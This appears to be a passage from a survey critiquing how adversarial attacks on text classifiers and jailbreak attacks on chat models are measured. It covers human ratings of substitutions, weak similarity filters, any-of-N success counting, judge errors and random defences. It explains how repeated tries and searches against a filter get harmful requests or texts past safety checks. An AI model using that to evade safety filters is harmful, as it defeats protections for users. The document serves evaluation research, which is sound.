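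In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues objected to the word "similar" because two passages that share nearly all their words look similar even if the one word that differs changes the meaning. They retested both attacks with a more direct question. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw the original and altered texts side by side with the differences highlighted, and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers used 100 successful texts for each combination of attack and dataset, collected ten ratings per text, and set 4 ("agree") as the lowest acceptable average.

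TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. On short film reviews, TextFooler averaged 3.37, equivalent to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the 0.91 in the original study. The two studies attacked different models, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole gap. For a typical text, only about five of the ten raters chose the most common answer, so the averages are more informative about an attack than about any single text.

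The genetic attack did better than TextFooler on grammar. LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. The genetic attack uses a language model to pick words that fit the context, which may explain the difference. Some errors were of kinds that people rarely make. Phrases like "want to knew" triggered one of the checker's rules 123 times in 3,115 altered texts and twice in the originals.

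TextFooler, the deterministic attack, preserved meaning better, while the stochastic genetic attack preserved grammar better. Neither result is strong evidence about the effect of fixed rules or random draws, because the attacks also had different constraints and targets. TextFooler attacked BERT and filtered its texts with a sentence encoder. The genetic attack targeted an older recurrent network and had no such filter. Morris and colleagues suspect that the lack of a filter lowered its meaning scores.

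### Setting the thresholds by human judgement

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which uses the same search as TextFooler but has stricter constraints. To set them, they had people judge pairs of words and pairs of passages with different levels of automatically measured similarity. Based on these judgements, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new word, up from 0.5 in the version of TextFooler they tested. They also required at least 0.98 between the original and altered passages, measured with a BERT-based encoder, and rejected any text in which LanguageTool found a new error.

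The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, before and after | Success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0%, 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2%, 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6%, 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | 94.5%, 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | 95.1%, 14.8% |

Under the stricter rules, TextFooler's success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset, so most of its success had depended on replacements that those rules exclude. The limit on word similarity mattered most. Removing it raised the success rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%. Removing the limit on passage similarity instead raised the rate to 22.9%, and removing the grammar check raised it to 5.8%.

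The new thresholds separate good texts from bad ones imperfectly. A set of texts with an average score of 4 can still include many that raters scored lower. Later ratings of individual words showed that the thresholds also exclude some harmless replacements, so the low success rates may make BERT look somewhat more robust than it is.

Morris and colleagues also ran the genetic search and TextFooler's greedy search under the same constraints, on 1,000 film reviews from MR. With the strict constraints, greedy search succeeded on 10.6% of reviews and genetic search on 12.0%. Raters gave the greedy search's texts 4.06 for preserving meaning and the genetic search's texts 4.11. Both searches changed about 11% of the words, but greedy search needed 27 queries and genetic search 4,432. The paper elsewhere reports a rating of 4.18 for the greedy version on the same dataset, so its two ratings for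 greedy search differ by 0.12, more than the 0.05 between the two searches.

Under equal constraints, raters saw practically no difference between the deterministic and stochastic searches. The researchers didn't collect ratings for this comparison under TextFooler's loose constraints, which allow more bad texts and could make the choice of search method matter more.

### One search method, four sources of words

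*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) examines four attacks that all use a greedy search with a word ranking but take their substitutes from different sources. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw 100 replacements per attack, each with a few words of context, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the meaning, with 5 standing for "somewhat agree".

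| Attack | Source of substitutes | Minimum sentence similarity | Average rating | Rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | embeddings | 0.878 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | none | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | masked language model | 0.2 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | masked language model | 0.936 | 1.85 | 3% |

Of the four attacks, BAE had the strictest limit on sentence similarity but the worst human rating for preserving meaning. Its masked language model proposes words that fit the context but may not be synonyms of the originals. Only TextFooler limited the distance between the old and new word. When Hauser and colleagues gave the others a similar limit, PWWS's success rate on Yelp fell from 92% to 33%, BERT-Attack's from 93% to 50%, and BAE's from 32% to 0.4%.

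The paper's most striking claim, that 96–99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning, is an estimate, since nobody rated whole texts. The researchers assume that if a share $q$ of single replacements is acceptable, a text with $i$ replacements has a probability $q^i$ of being acceptable. For TextFooler, $q$ is 24%, which gives 5.8% for two replacements and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of replacements that each attack makes gives an acceptable share of about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

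The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent, which they aren't. It is also strict, because a text fails if even one word gets an average score below 5. A review that calls a film "boring" instead of "dull" may lose a shade of meaning but stay just as negative, in which case the correct label hasn't changed.

### Asking people for the label

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested whether people still gave altered reviews their original label. They showed 378 adults more than 3,000 reviews of up to 50 words, some original and others altered by nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants first labelled reviews as positive or negative without seeing the originals. Later they saw other reviews side by side with their altered versions and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning was preserved.

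People chose the dataset's label for 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for a drop of about 17 percentage points. The paper's introduction emphasises the 28% of altered texts that people labelled differently from the dataset, but people also disagreed with the dataset on 11% of the unaltered texts.

The table covers seven of the attacks. The genetic attack is a faster version of the one by Alzantot and colleagues.

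| Attack | Search | Source of substitutes | People chose the correct label | Meaning (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | greedy | embeddings | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| Genetic | stochastic | embeddings | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | greedy | WordNet | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | greedy | masked language model | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| Swarm | stochastic | HowNet | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | greedy | masked language model | 55.4% | 1.70 |
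| CLARE | greedy | masked language model | 55.4% | 1.70 |

TextFooler and the genetic attack both take their substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, and their results differ by only 1.7 points. Each attack received roughly 210 labels, so that gap could easily be chance. By contrast, two greedy attacks, TextFooler and BAE, are 30 points apart, and the two stochastic attacks are 21 points apart. Random guessing between the two possible labels would be right half the time, so people did only slightly better than chance on BAE's and CLARE's texts.

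The comparison isn't perfectly controlled because the attacks kept their usual constraints, so the effect of the word source can't be separated from that of the filters. Dyrmishi and colleagues also used genetic texts with at most 20% of the words changed, while other attacks could change up to 40%, which may have helped the genetic attack's meaning score. Still, together with the ratings under equal constraints, the results suggest that loss of meaning depends at least as much on which words an attack may use as on how it searches among them.

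Participants also suspected that a computer had changed 60% of the altered texts, compared with 21% of the originals. This suspicion matters much more to an attacker whose text must get past both a filter and a reader, such as a scammer, than to one whose text only a program will process.

### How few of the substitutes are synonyms

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) traced the problem to the candidate sets. They checked the words against WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means "express a good opinion of", and its only synonym in that sense is "commend". WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate" under a different sense, as in recommending that somebody stay at home. PWWS puts the synonyms for all senses into one candidate set.

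PWWS replaced 26,600 words in 4,140 news articles that it altered successfully. Only about 20% of the replacements were synonyms for the right sense of the original word, and 75% were synonyms for a wrong sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb. This fits the ratings by Hauser and colleagues, in which people gave PWWS's word pairs 3.83 out of 7 when they saw the words alone, nearly the same as TextFooler's, but only 2.70 when they saw them in context.

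Other sources contained even fewer synonyms. A word's 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings included, on average, 0.22 synonyms for the right sense of the word and 1.01 for a wrong sense. BERT's top 30 predictions for a masked word included an average of 0.08 for the right sense and 0.36 for a wrong sense. About 27 of the 30 embedding neighbours and 29 of the 30 BERT predictions had no listed relation to the original word.

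WordNet is a strict test, since a word can be a good replacement in context without being a listed synonym. Chiang and Lee did not have people rate the unlisted words, but most of the examples they print look unrelated to the originals. TextFooler did fairly well with human readers, which shows that a filter can produce usable text from a poor set of candidates. But an attack with 30 candidates and no reliable filter will mostly choose among words that mean something else, whether it chooses by rule or at random.

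### Checking whole collections by hand

Human checks can also clean a test set. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the AdvGLUE benchmark by running attacks on five language tasks and discarding the bad results. Five trained annotators labelled each text that reached them, and a text stayed in only if at least four of them gave it its original label.

Automatic filters removed 60–80% of the generated texts before any annotator saw them, because the texts failed to fool other models or had more than 15% of their words changed. Neither reason shows that the meaning had changed, although the paper's abstract attributes the total loss of about 90% of the texts to changed meanings and misled annotators. Of the texts that passed the filters, 30–40% failed because the annotators disagreed with each other, and another 20–30% because they agreed on a different label. That is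 still a high failure rate, especially for texts that had already passed a limit on edits.

The swarm attack and TextFooler each lost an average of 94% of their texts over the five tasks. An attack that rewrites whole sentences to fit a chosen grammatical structure lost 93%. Among the attacks on individual words, TextBugger had the lowest average loss, 90%. It relies mainly on misspellings such as "fo01ish", which readers can usually correct, whereas they cannot recover a word that the attack has replaced.

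Results were worse still in a 2024 competition, which Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*. Teams received classifiers that judge the credibility of texts and tried to fool them by making small changes to the texts. For the manual check, CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* pairs altered fact-checking texts with their originals. At least two annotators judged each pair, and a third joined when they disagreed.

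*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), by one of the teams, reports that annotators found the meaning preserved in only 11% of the team's examples, far below its automatic score. The team checked a sample itself and estimated the share at about 15%. It points out that editing one sentence leaves most of a longer text unchanged, which keeps an automatic score high, whereas the annotators judged each text as a whole. The annotators' standard is the right one for fact-checking, because one altered sentence can turn a true claim into a false one. BeamAttack's share was similarly low, at 7%, in ratings that used the same three categories (preserved, changed, nonsense).

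### The fewest edits and the closest meaning

An attack with fewer edits does not necessarily keep the meaning better. A film review in Morris and colleagues' appendix calls a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and BERT's label changed from negative to positive. The new phrase can mean "simply memorable", the opposite of the original. A paraphrase such as "it held my attention, but I have already forgotten most of it" would keep the reviewer's judgement, but it would score far worse than TextFooler's version on edit count because it changes nearly every word.

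An attack that makes few edits tends to change the words that most affect the classifier's decision. In a review, these are often also the words that most affect a reader's judgement, so beam search's low edit counts are not evidence that it preserves meaning.

A reader can check one replaced word quickly but has to compare a rewritten text with its original sentence by sentence, and may miss a detail that the rewrite dropped. Each further replacement is also another chance to introduce an error, as the formula from Hauser and colleagues shows. When Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news articles, automatically measured similarity fell steadily as the number rose.

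Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people rated texts with more changed words as less clear, more suspicious and less faithful to the original meaning. But the number of changes had no measurable effect on whether people chose the correct label. Fewer edits seem to be better if everything else is equal, but it rarely is, because attacks that make fewer edits often do so by choosing from a larger or looser set of words.

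The agreement between edit counts and automatic similarity scores is also weaker evidence than it seems. Similarity scores depend heavily on shared words, so the two agree partly because both measure word overlap.

Rewriting doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. The sentence-rewriting attack in AdvGLUE lost nearly as many texts as the word-replacement attacks, although it used a small neural network from 2018 that current language models far surpass. Models that write better create a different problem, because they can improve the text. *Breaking the Reviewer*, which tests changes of style as well as word replacement, counts an attack as successful if it raises a paper's total score by at least one point, even if the rewrite made the paper clearer and so deserved the higher score.

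### Where similarity scores go wrong

Most sentence encoders have had little training to distinguish passages that share nearly all their words. Chiang and Lee replaced words in news articles with synonyms, antonyms or random words and measured the similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder. The scores for antonyms followed almost the same curve as those for synonyms. Even with random common words, the similarity stayed roughly above 0.80, while attacks often set their threshold around 0.85 or lower. Several other encoders behaved the same way.

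They compared passages of about 15 words around each replacement, as TextFooler and BAE do. When they compared whole articles, the scores were even higher, because one word is a smaller part of a longer text. A fixed threshold is therefore more lenient for longer texts.

Similarity between individual words has a different weakness. Counter-fitted embeddings, which were built to separate synonyms from antonyms, do so almost perfectly, but they are poor at telling a synonym in the right sense from one in the wrong sense. Chiang and Lee measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which in their tests is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for a random one. The area was 0.98 for antonyms and 0.63 for wrong senses. It was 0.43 for other forms of the same word, which means that "recommends" tends to score closer to "recommend" than a real synonym does. A higher similarity threshold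 therefore favours changes of word form, many of them ungrammatical.

Yet Hauser and colleagues found that both kinds of score rose clearly with human ratings. The two findings are compatible, because a score can be right on average and still make a bad filter when few texts keep their meaning. Suppose that 1,000 altered texts fool a classifier and only 50 of them keep the meaning. A filter that passes 80% of those 50 and 10% of the other 950 would let through 40 texts that keep the meaning and 95 that don't. Only about 30% of the texts that passed would be real adversarial examples.

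### Grading an attack by the score it optimised

The problem gets worse when an attack searches for texts that satisfy the filter. If each bad text has a 10% chance of passing, and these chances are independent, an attack that tries 20 bad texts has an 88% chance of finding at least one that passes, and one is enough. The attack will tend to return texts on which the filter is wrong, and a report that uses the same filter to measure quality will count them as good.

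LanguageTool found no new grammar errors in TFAdjusted's output on any of the five datasets, but this result was guaranteed because the attack had rejected every text in which the tool found one. Chiang and Lee read the texts and noticed that many of the replacements were wrong verb forms. They then took 1,039 news texts in which the tool had found no errors and deliberately broke an average of 4.37 verbs in each. The tool reported 0.97 errors per text. TFAdjusted's strict similarity thresholds had pushed it towards changes of word form, most of which the grammar checker missed.

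Dyrmishi and colleagues found a similar gap between people and software. LanguageTool detected errors in 17.7% of their altered texts, while people who saw both versions said the attack had added errors in 40.6%. People aren't a perfect standard for grammar, but the gap is large enough that finding no errors with LanguageTool is only weak evidence that a text has none.

The same caution applies to any attack whose objective includes a similarity score. R&R's objective, for example, uses the same encoder that determines which of its texts count as successes. A search that makes thousands of queries has more chances to find texts that score well without preserving the meaning than one that makes a few dozen. However, under TFAdjusted's constraints, genetic search made about 160 times as many queries as greedy search, and people rated its texts no lower for preserving meaning.

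Chiang and Lee recommend testing the filters on the kind of distorted text that attacks produce, and using encoders trained to detect small changes of meaning. A simpler precaution is to grade the results with a measure that the attack never used. Human ratings meet that condition, provided the raters see what changed and are asked about meaning rather than similarity.

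## Measuring success when the target model answers at random

For the classifiers in most of the earlier experiments, one call shows whether an altered text fools the model. A language model that draws its answers at random can get the same text wrong on one call and right on the next, so the result of a single call depends partly on chance.

Suppose that a language model labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". For the altered review "A lacklustre script misuses a gifted cast", it gives the wrong label, "positive", a probability of 0.55. At temperature zero it picks the likelier label, so the attack succeeds on every call, apart from rare numerical differences. At a temperature of 1, the attack succeeds on 55% of calls. If another edit gave "positive" a probability of 0.45, it would never succeed at temperature zero but would succeed on 45% of calls at a temperature of 1. Testing only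 at temperature zero would therefore exaggerate the difference between two almost equally good edits.

Chance has more opportunities to affect a longer answer. When a model works through a problem in steps, one different word near the start can change the result. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found that testing only a model's most likely answer overstates its robustness.

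### Any of N tries, or all of k

Let $p$ be the probability that one call on a fixed text succeeds for the attacker. If the calls are independent, all $N$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P(\text{any of } N) = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

The chance that $k$ calls all succeed is

$$P(\text{all } k) = p^k.$$

With $p=0.5$ and ten tries, the first rule gives 99.9% and the second 0.1%. Both figures describe the same text and the same model.

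The right rule for counting an attack as successful depends on what the attacker needs. A spammer who can resend a message until the filter lets it through needs only one success. A researcher building a test set wants texts that fool the model nearly every time. For somebody with a single chance, such as a job applicant whose letter a model will read once, the relevant figure is $p$, the probability that the text fools the model on a single run.

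Under the any-of-N rule, even a very weak attack looks strong after enough tries. A text that succeeds on 1% of calls has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 calls. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, take the figure of 392 from a published comparison of two attacks on a chat model's safety training, in which one attack scored 89% and the other 31%. In effect, the first score counted a request as a success if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the second allowed one response per request. The two scores therefore can't show which attack is better.

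The formulas also assume that every call makes a fresh draw. If the attack software stores the model's first answer, as TextAttack does, or the server uses the same seed each time, all ten calls return the same result, and both rules give the same figure as a single call.

Few studies call the target model enough times to measure each text's success probability $p$ well. A text that succeeds on a quarter of calls has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 calls are enough to estimate $p$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

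### How an average hides differences between inputs

Papers usually report one success rate for a whole dataset, which averages $p$ over many inputs. Putting that average into either formula gives the wrong answer if some inputs are easier to attack than others. The table shows three invented datasets with the same average.

| Chance of success per call | One call | Any of ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
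| 0.5 for every input | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 for half, 0.1 for half | 50% | 82.6% | 17.4% |
| 1 for half, 0 for half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the last dataset, repeating the attempts doesn't change the rates, because each input always succeeds or always fails. In general, differences between inputs make the any-of-N rate lower and the all-of-k rate higher than they would be if every input had the average success rate. As the number of tries grows, the any-of-N rate approaches the share of inputs that can succeed, and the all-of-k rate approaches the share that never fail.

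Chouldechova and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They sent 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2, a chat model from 2023, and drew 49 responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings. The average success rate for one response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose clearly with temperature.

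Two changes cancelled out in the average. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others that had almost never succeeded now did so occasionally. An occasional success barely affects the average, but a request with a 5% chance per response has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 responses.

### An attack that does nothing

Random answers can also make a worthless attack look successful. Suppose a model gets a question wrong on 30% of calls, and an attack rewords the question up to ten times, stopping at the first wrong answer. Even if the rewordings have no effect, the attack succeeds with probability $1-0.7^{10}$, or 97%.

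Sending the original question once more would not expose this, because the model would fail on it only 30% of the time. The original question has to be sent as many times as the attack called the model. In this example, the model would then also fail at least once 97% of the time, which would show that the rewordings added nothing.

Another check is to rerun the model on the text that the attack returned. The attack chose that text because the model had just answered it incorrectly, which may have been chance. If the model gets the original text wrong 30% of the time and the rewording had no effect, it will get the reworded text wrong on only about 30% of the reruns.

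Chouldechova and colleagues checked a published study of 17 attacks. For one version of Llama 2, that study reported a success rate of 31% for unaltered requests sent once each, and 88% for the best attack, which had about 50 tries per request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the 83% and the 88% are not exactly comparable, but most of the best attack's apparent advantage could have come from its extra tries. Some requests were also harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so answering them was not really a safety failure.

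### Repeated sampling in mathematical reasoning

*Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) ran both checks on an attack that rewrites mathematical questions. One language model rewrites a question, the target model answers it, and another language model checks that the question's meaning is unchanged and the answer is wrong. The rewriting model receives the results of its earlier attempts. The attack runs five such conversations in parallel, with up to three rewrites in each, so the target gets at most 15 versions of a question, and the attack succeeds if the target answers any of them wrongly.

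In one example, a man buys 16 glasses at \$5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The correct total is \$64. The altered version says he also bought a vase for \$10 and asks for the price of the glasses alone. Llama 3 8B worked out \$64 and then added the \$10 for the vase.

The attack used only questions that the target had answered correctly. The researchers ran their checks on two models, Llama 3.2 1B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on that larger model's answers. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and MATH-500 contains harder ones. The middle columns show the share of questions with at least one wrong answer.

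| Model and dataset | Unaltered questions, repeated | Attack | Correct when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 68.0% | 94.0% | 47.1% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 78.1% | 88.6% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 39.3% | 61.7% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek, MATH-500 | 42.0% | 62.7% | 46.5% |

Repeating the unaltered questions as many times as the attack called the model produced a failure rate 64% to 88% as high as the attack's. Altering the questions added another 10.5 to 26 percentage points. These two columns show that the alteration has a real effect, but a smaller one than the attack's failure rates suggest. They don't support Hou and colleagues' conclusion that the failures come mainly from their attack.

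The comparison is also uneven because the attack's figures come from the main experiment, where the target ran at temperature zero, while the repeated sampling used a temperature of 0.6. At temperature zero, repeating a question that the model has answered correctly would have caused almost no failures. But if the right answer is only slightly more probable than a wrong one, almost any rewording may change the model's answer. A better check at temperature zero would test the model on the same number of ordinary paraphrases, written without any attempt to cause an error.

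Hou and colleagues don't explain whether each unaltered question got 15 calls or only as many as the attack had needed before it succeeded. In the second case, the questions that broke most easily would have had the fewest chances to fail by luck, and the repeated-sampling figures would be too low.

The reruns are better evidence that the attack works. The researchers sent each successful altered question to the target five more times at a temperature of 0.6. The target answered correctly 41% to 54% of the time, so it still got roughly half of the calls wrong.

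The natural comparison is the failure rate of the unaltered questions on a single call, which the paper doesn't give. For the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, where the attack needed about 12 queries on average, we can estimate it roughly with the any-of-N formula. If all questions were equally hard, a 39% chance of at least one failure in 12 tries would imply a 4% chance of failure per try. Because questions differ in difficulty, the true average must be higher than 4%, but it can't exceed 39%. The altered questions failed on 46% of reruns. They were probably harder than average to begin with, since the attack had succeeded on them, but the alteration still seems to have made errors much more likely on a single call.

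Hou and colleagues report only averages, and an average failure rate of about half could describe two very different outcomes. The target model might fail on each altered question about half of the time, in which case it would fail on few of them in all five reruns. Or it might always fail on half of the questions and never on the rest, which would mean that half of the attack's successes were luck.

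Changed meaning is unlikely to explain the failures. Three people checked 120 altered questions and found that 117 kept the original meaning and had received a wrong answer. The models were small, however. The attack also caused failures on 23% of the competition problems that the much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking had answered correctly, but the researchers did not rerun the unaltered problems on that model.

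### Errors by the judge

Mathematical answers are easy to mark because each question has one correct result. For other free-text answers, the judge's mistakes affect the success rate too. Let $\alpha$ be the true chance that the attack succeeds. The judge recognises a real success with probability $t$ and wrongly accepts a failure with probability $f$. The success rate that it reports will then average

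$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can rank two equally robust models differently. In their example, the attack succeeds half of the time on both models and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens, for instance, if the judge correctly labels 90% of real successes and mislabels 30% of failures as successes on one model, but the corresponding rates on the other are 76% and 16%. Researchers therefore need both error rates, not just overall accuracy, for each target model. They also need them for each attack, since some attacks produce garbled answers that judges tend to count as successes.

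Under the any-of-N rule, wrong acceptances add up over the tries, as they do when an attack searches against a faulty similarity filter.

The all-of-k rule has the opposite weakness. If the judge accepts a clearly successful answer 95% of the time, the chance that it will accept that answer ten times in a row is only about 60%. Repeated verdicts also don't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

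### The Great Pretender

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, measured how much such random variation affects published success rates. They tested four attacks that try to get a harmful answer from a chat model: Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo. The targets were five models from Meta, Google and IBM, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Two versions of Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, served as judges. The researchers ran each attack with five seeds.

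In the main test, an attack counted as successful only if the judge gave ten "harmful" verdicts in a row. Compared with a single verdict, this lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The order of the attacks stayed the same, with PAIR ahead of TAP and TAP ahead of Best-of-N. Success rates were also lower with the larger version of Llama Guard as the judge, by up to 20 points for the largest target.

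The results suggest that the fall of 12 to 24 points in the success rate measures how often the judge's verdicts on the same answer differed, although the paper's abstract presents it as a sign that the attacks don't work consistently on repeated attempts. When the judge ran at temperature zero, ten verdicts gave exactly the same success rate as one. If the target had written a new answer for each verdict, some answers would almost certainly have differed, and the rate would have fallen even with a perfectly steady judge. The ten verdicts must therefore have been on the same saved answer, so the fall doesn't measure how often the attack would work again.

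A few doubtful answers can cause a fall of this size. In an example from the paper, a judge always calls seven of ten answers harmful and calls each of the other three harmful half of the time. With one verdict per answer, the success rate averages 85% but can be anywhere from 70% to 100%. With ten verdicts per answer, the three doubtful answers almost never pass, so the success rate is almost always 70%.

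On average, the single-verdict rate correctly estimates how often the judge accepts an answer, although Monteuuis and colleagues describe it as inflated. The ten-verdict rate is lower because its test is stricter, which also excludes real successes that the judge usually but not always recognises. Neither rate measures how many answers were truly harmful, since that would require comparing the judge's verdicts with people's.

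The judge's temperature had the largest effect, but the paper's introduction and results section describe its direction differently. According to the introduction, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the single-verdict success rate by up to 54 points. According to the results section, the same change lowers success rates by 15 to 54 points, with the largest drop under the ten-verdict rule, where Crescendo's rate fell from 86% to 32%.

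The arithmetic supports the results section. At temperature zero, the judge always gives its likelier verdict. An answer with a 60% chance of a "harmful" verdict at a temperature of 1 therefore passes all ten checks at temperature zero, but only 0.6% of the time at a temperature of 1. An answer with a 40% chance fails at temperature zero and almost always fails at a temperature of 1. Under the ten-verdict rule, a higher temperature can therefore lower the success rate a lot but hardly raise it. With a single verdict, a higher temperature makes the first answer less likely to pass and the second more likely, so the success rate could move either way.

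Changing the target model's temperature shifted success rates by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. Changing the attack's seed shifted them by at most 20 points in most combinations, but by 50 points for Best-of-N with the larger judge and the ten-verdict rule.

The seed results come from only ten harmful requests, so one changed outcome moves the success rate by ten points. If each request had an even chance of success in every run, the best and worst of five runs would differ by more than 30 points on average by luck alone. Best-of-N's spread of 50 points is therefore weak evidence that it is unusually sensitive to its seed, and a spread of 20 points is weak evidence that other attacks are not. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a general warning that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. With five successes in ten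 independent tries, the 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 76%.

An appendix to *The Great Pretender* instead bases its confidence intervals on 1,000 requests and five seeds, or 5,000 runs. At a success rate of 50%, the interval would extend only 1.4 percentage points on either side. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Even with 1,000 requests, an interval that treats all 5,000 runs as independent would probably be too narrow, because five runs on the same request tend to have similar results.

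### Defences that add randomness

Some defences deliberately make the target random by changing the input before the model reads it. They may mask words or replace characters at random, for example, to try to disrupt the attacker's edits. Such a defence can look strong in a test for reasons that have little to do with real protection.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked three chat models with 50 harmful requests. The attacker knew every detail of the model and its defence. The table shows the share of requests that the models still refused.

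| Model | No defence or a deterministic one | Random token replacement | Random masking | Random character changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0% | 82% | 86% | 62% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0–2% | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 82% | 80% | 64% |

Chen and colleagues doubt that the models were as robust as the random defences' far better results suggest. They argue that the attack failed because randomness disrupted its search. The attacker could add 20 tokens to each request, which is enough to change what the whole text appears to ask for, so a safety filter should be easy to mislead.

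Against a deterministic target, a search method needs only one call to score each text. Against a random target, a worse text can score higher by luck, and the search then builds on it. Suppose one text succeeds on 50% of calls and another on 52%. An attacker who sees only successes and failures needs about 5,000 calls on each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. Scores from inside the model give more information, but they also vary with each random change to the input. A search that stops early because of this noise will miss texts that would have worked.

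A failed attack therefore gives only an upper limit on robustness. This hardly matters for the deterministic defences, whose measured robustness was already close to zero. The true robustness of the random defences could lie anywhere between zero and the measured figure.

A proven lower limit narrows that range. Chen and colleagues used randomised smoothing, the method behind the certificates from random word deletion, to prove that random token replacement protects a safety filter built on Llama 3 8B against an average of about six changed tokens in the added text. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who may change 20 tokens, so the failed attack is the only evidence of protection in that case.

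In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether randomness itself protects a model. They worked with image classifiers, but the argument about repeated tries applies equally to text. They made a deterministic version of each of three random defences by fixing the seed, so that the defence added the same noise every time.

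For two of the defences, the fixed version was about as robust as the random one. In one of these, the classifier votes on several noisy copies of an image, and the two versions performed equally well once there were about five copies. The protection came from the voting, which doesn't need fresh noise for each image. The third defence adds noise, then removes it with an image-generating model. Its measured robustness was 88% with random noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two patterns used in turn. With three patterns, it matched the random version. Most of the protection remained without randomness. The rest could be real protection or the result of a harder search, and the test can't show which.

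Randomness also gives a persistent attacker more chances. Even if a random defence classifies an image correctly 99% of the time, an attacker who submits the same image 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one error. With a fixed seed, the image gets the same answer each time, so resubmitting it is useless. The drawback is that an image that fools the fixed version once will fool it on every later try.

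Repeated tries can also weaken a proven guarantee, because for these defences the guarantee applies to the average over the random changes. Suppose a filter makes one random change per submission and is proven to catch a harmful text with a probability of at least 95%. If the true probability is exactly 95%, an attacker who submits the text 14 times has a 51% chance of getting it through at least once. Averaging over many randomly changed copies before each decision makes the filter's output much more consistent, but requires running the model on every copy.

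## Rerunning an attack and getting the same result

People who rerun an attack may want any of three things. Someone debugging an attack wants the same code to return the same altered text. Someone measuring an attack's strength wants a new run, with new random draws, to give about the same success rate. Another team wants to know whether its own code, perhaps with other models, would lead to the same conclusion, such as that beam search needs fewer edits than a ranked greedy search.

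A fixed seed only helps reproduce the same text. When it works, the success rate is also the same, but only because the second run is a copy of the first. A 40% success rate with one seed doesn't show whether another seed would give 35% or 45%.

Even with the same seed, a tiny numerical difference can make two runs of a genetic attack diverge until they have little else in common. If one score changes in its last digit, the attack may pick a different parent. The random number generator still supplies the same numbers, but the program now applies them to different texts. If a child then breaks a constraint, TextAttack mixes its parents again, which uses extra random numbers and shifts all the later draws.

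### How rounding can redirect a greedy attack

A deterministic attack can also give different results when rerun, if rounding reverses the order of two nearly equal scores. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates rounding with numbers that keep only three digits. The same arithmetic applies to the invented review "A dull script wastes a gifted cast".

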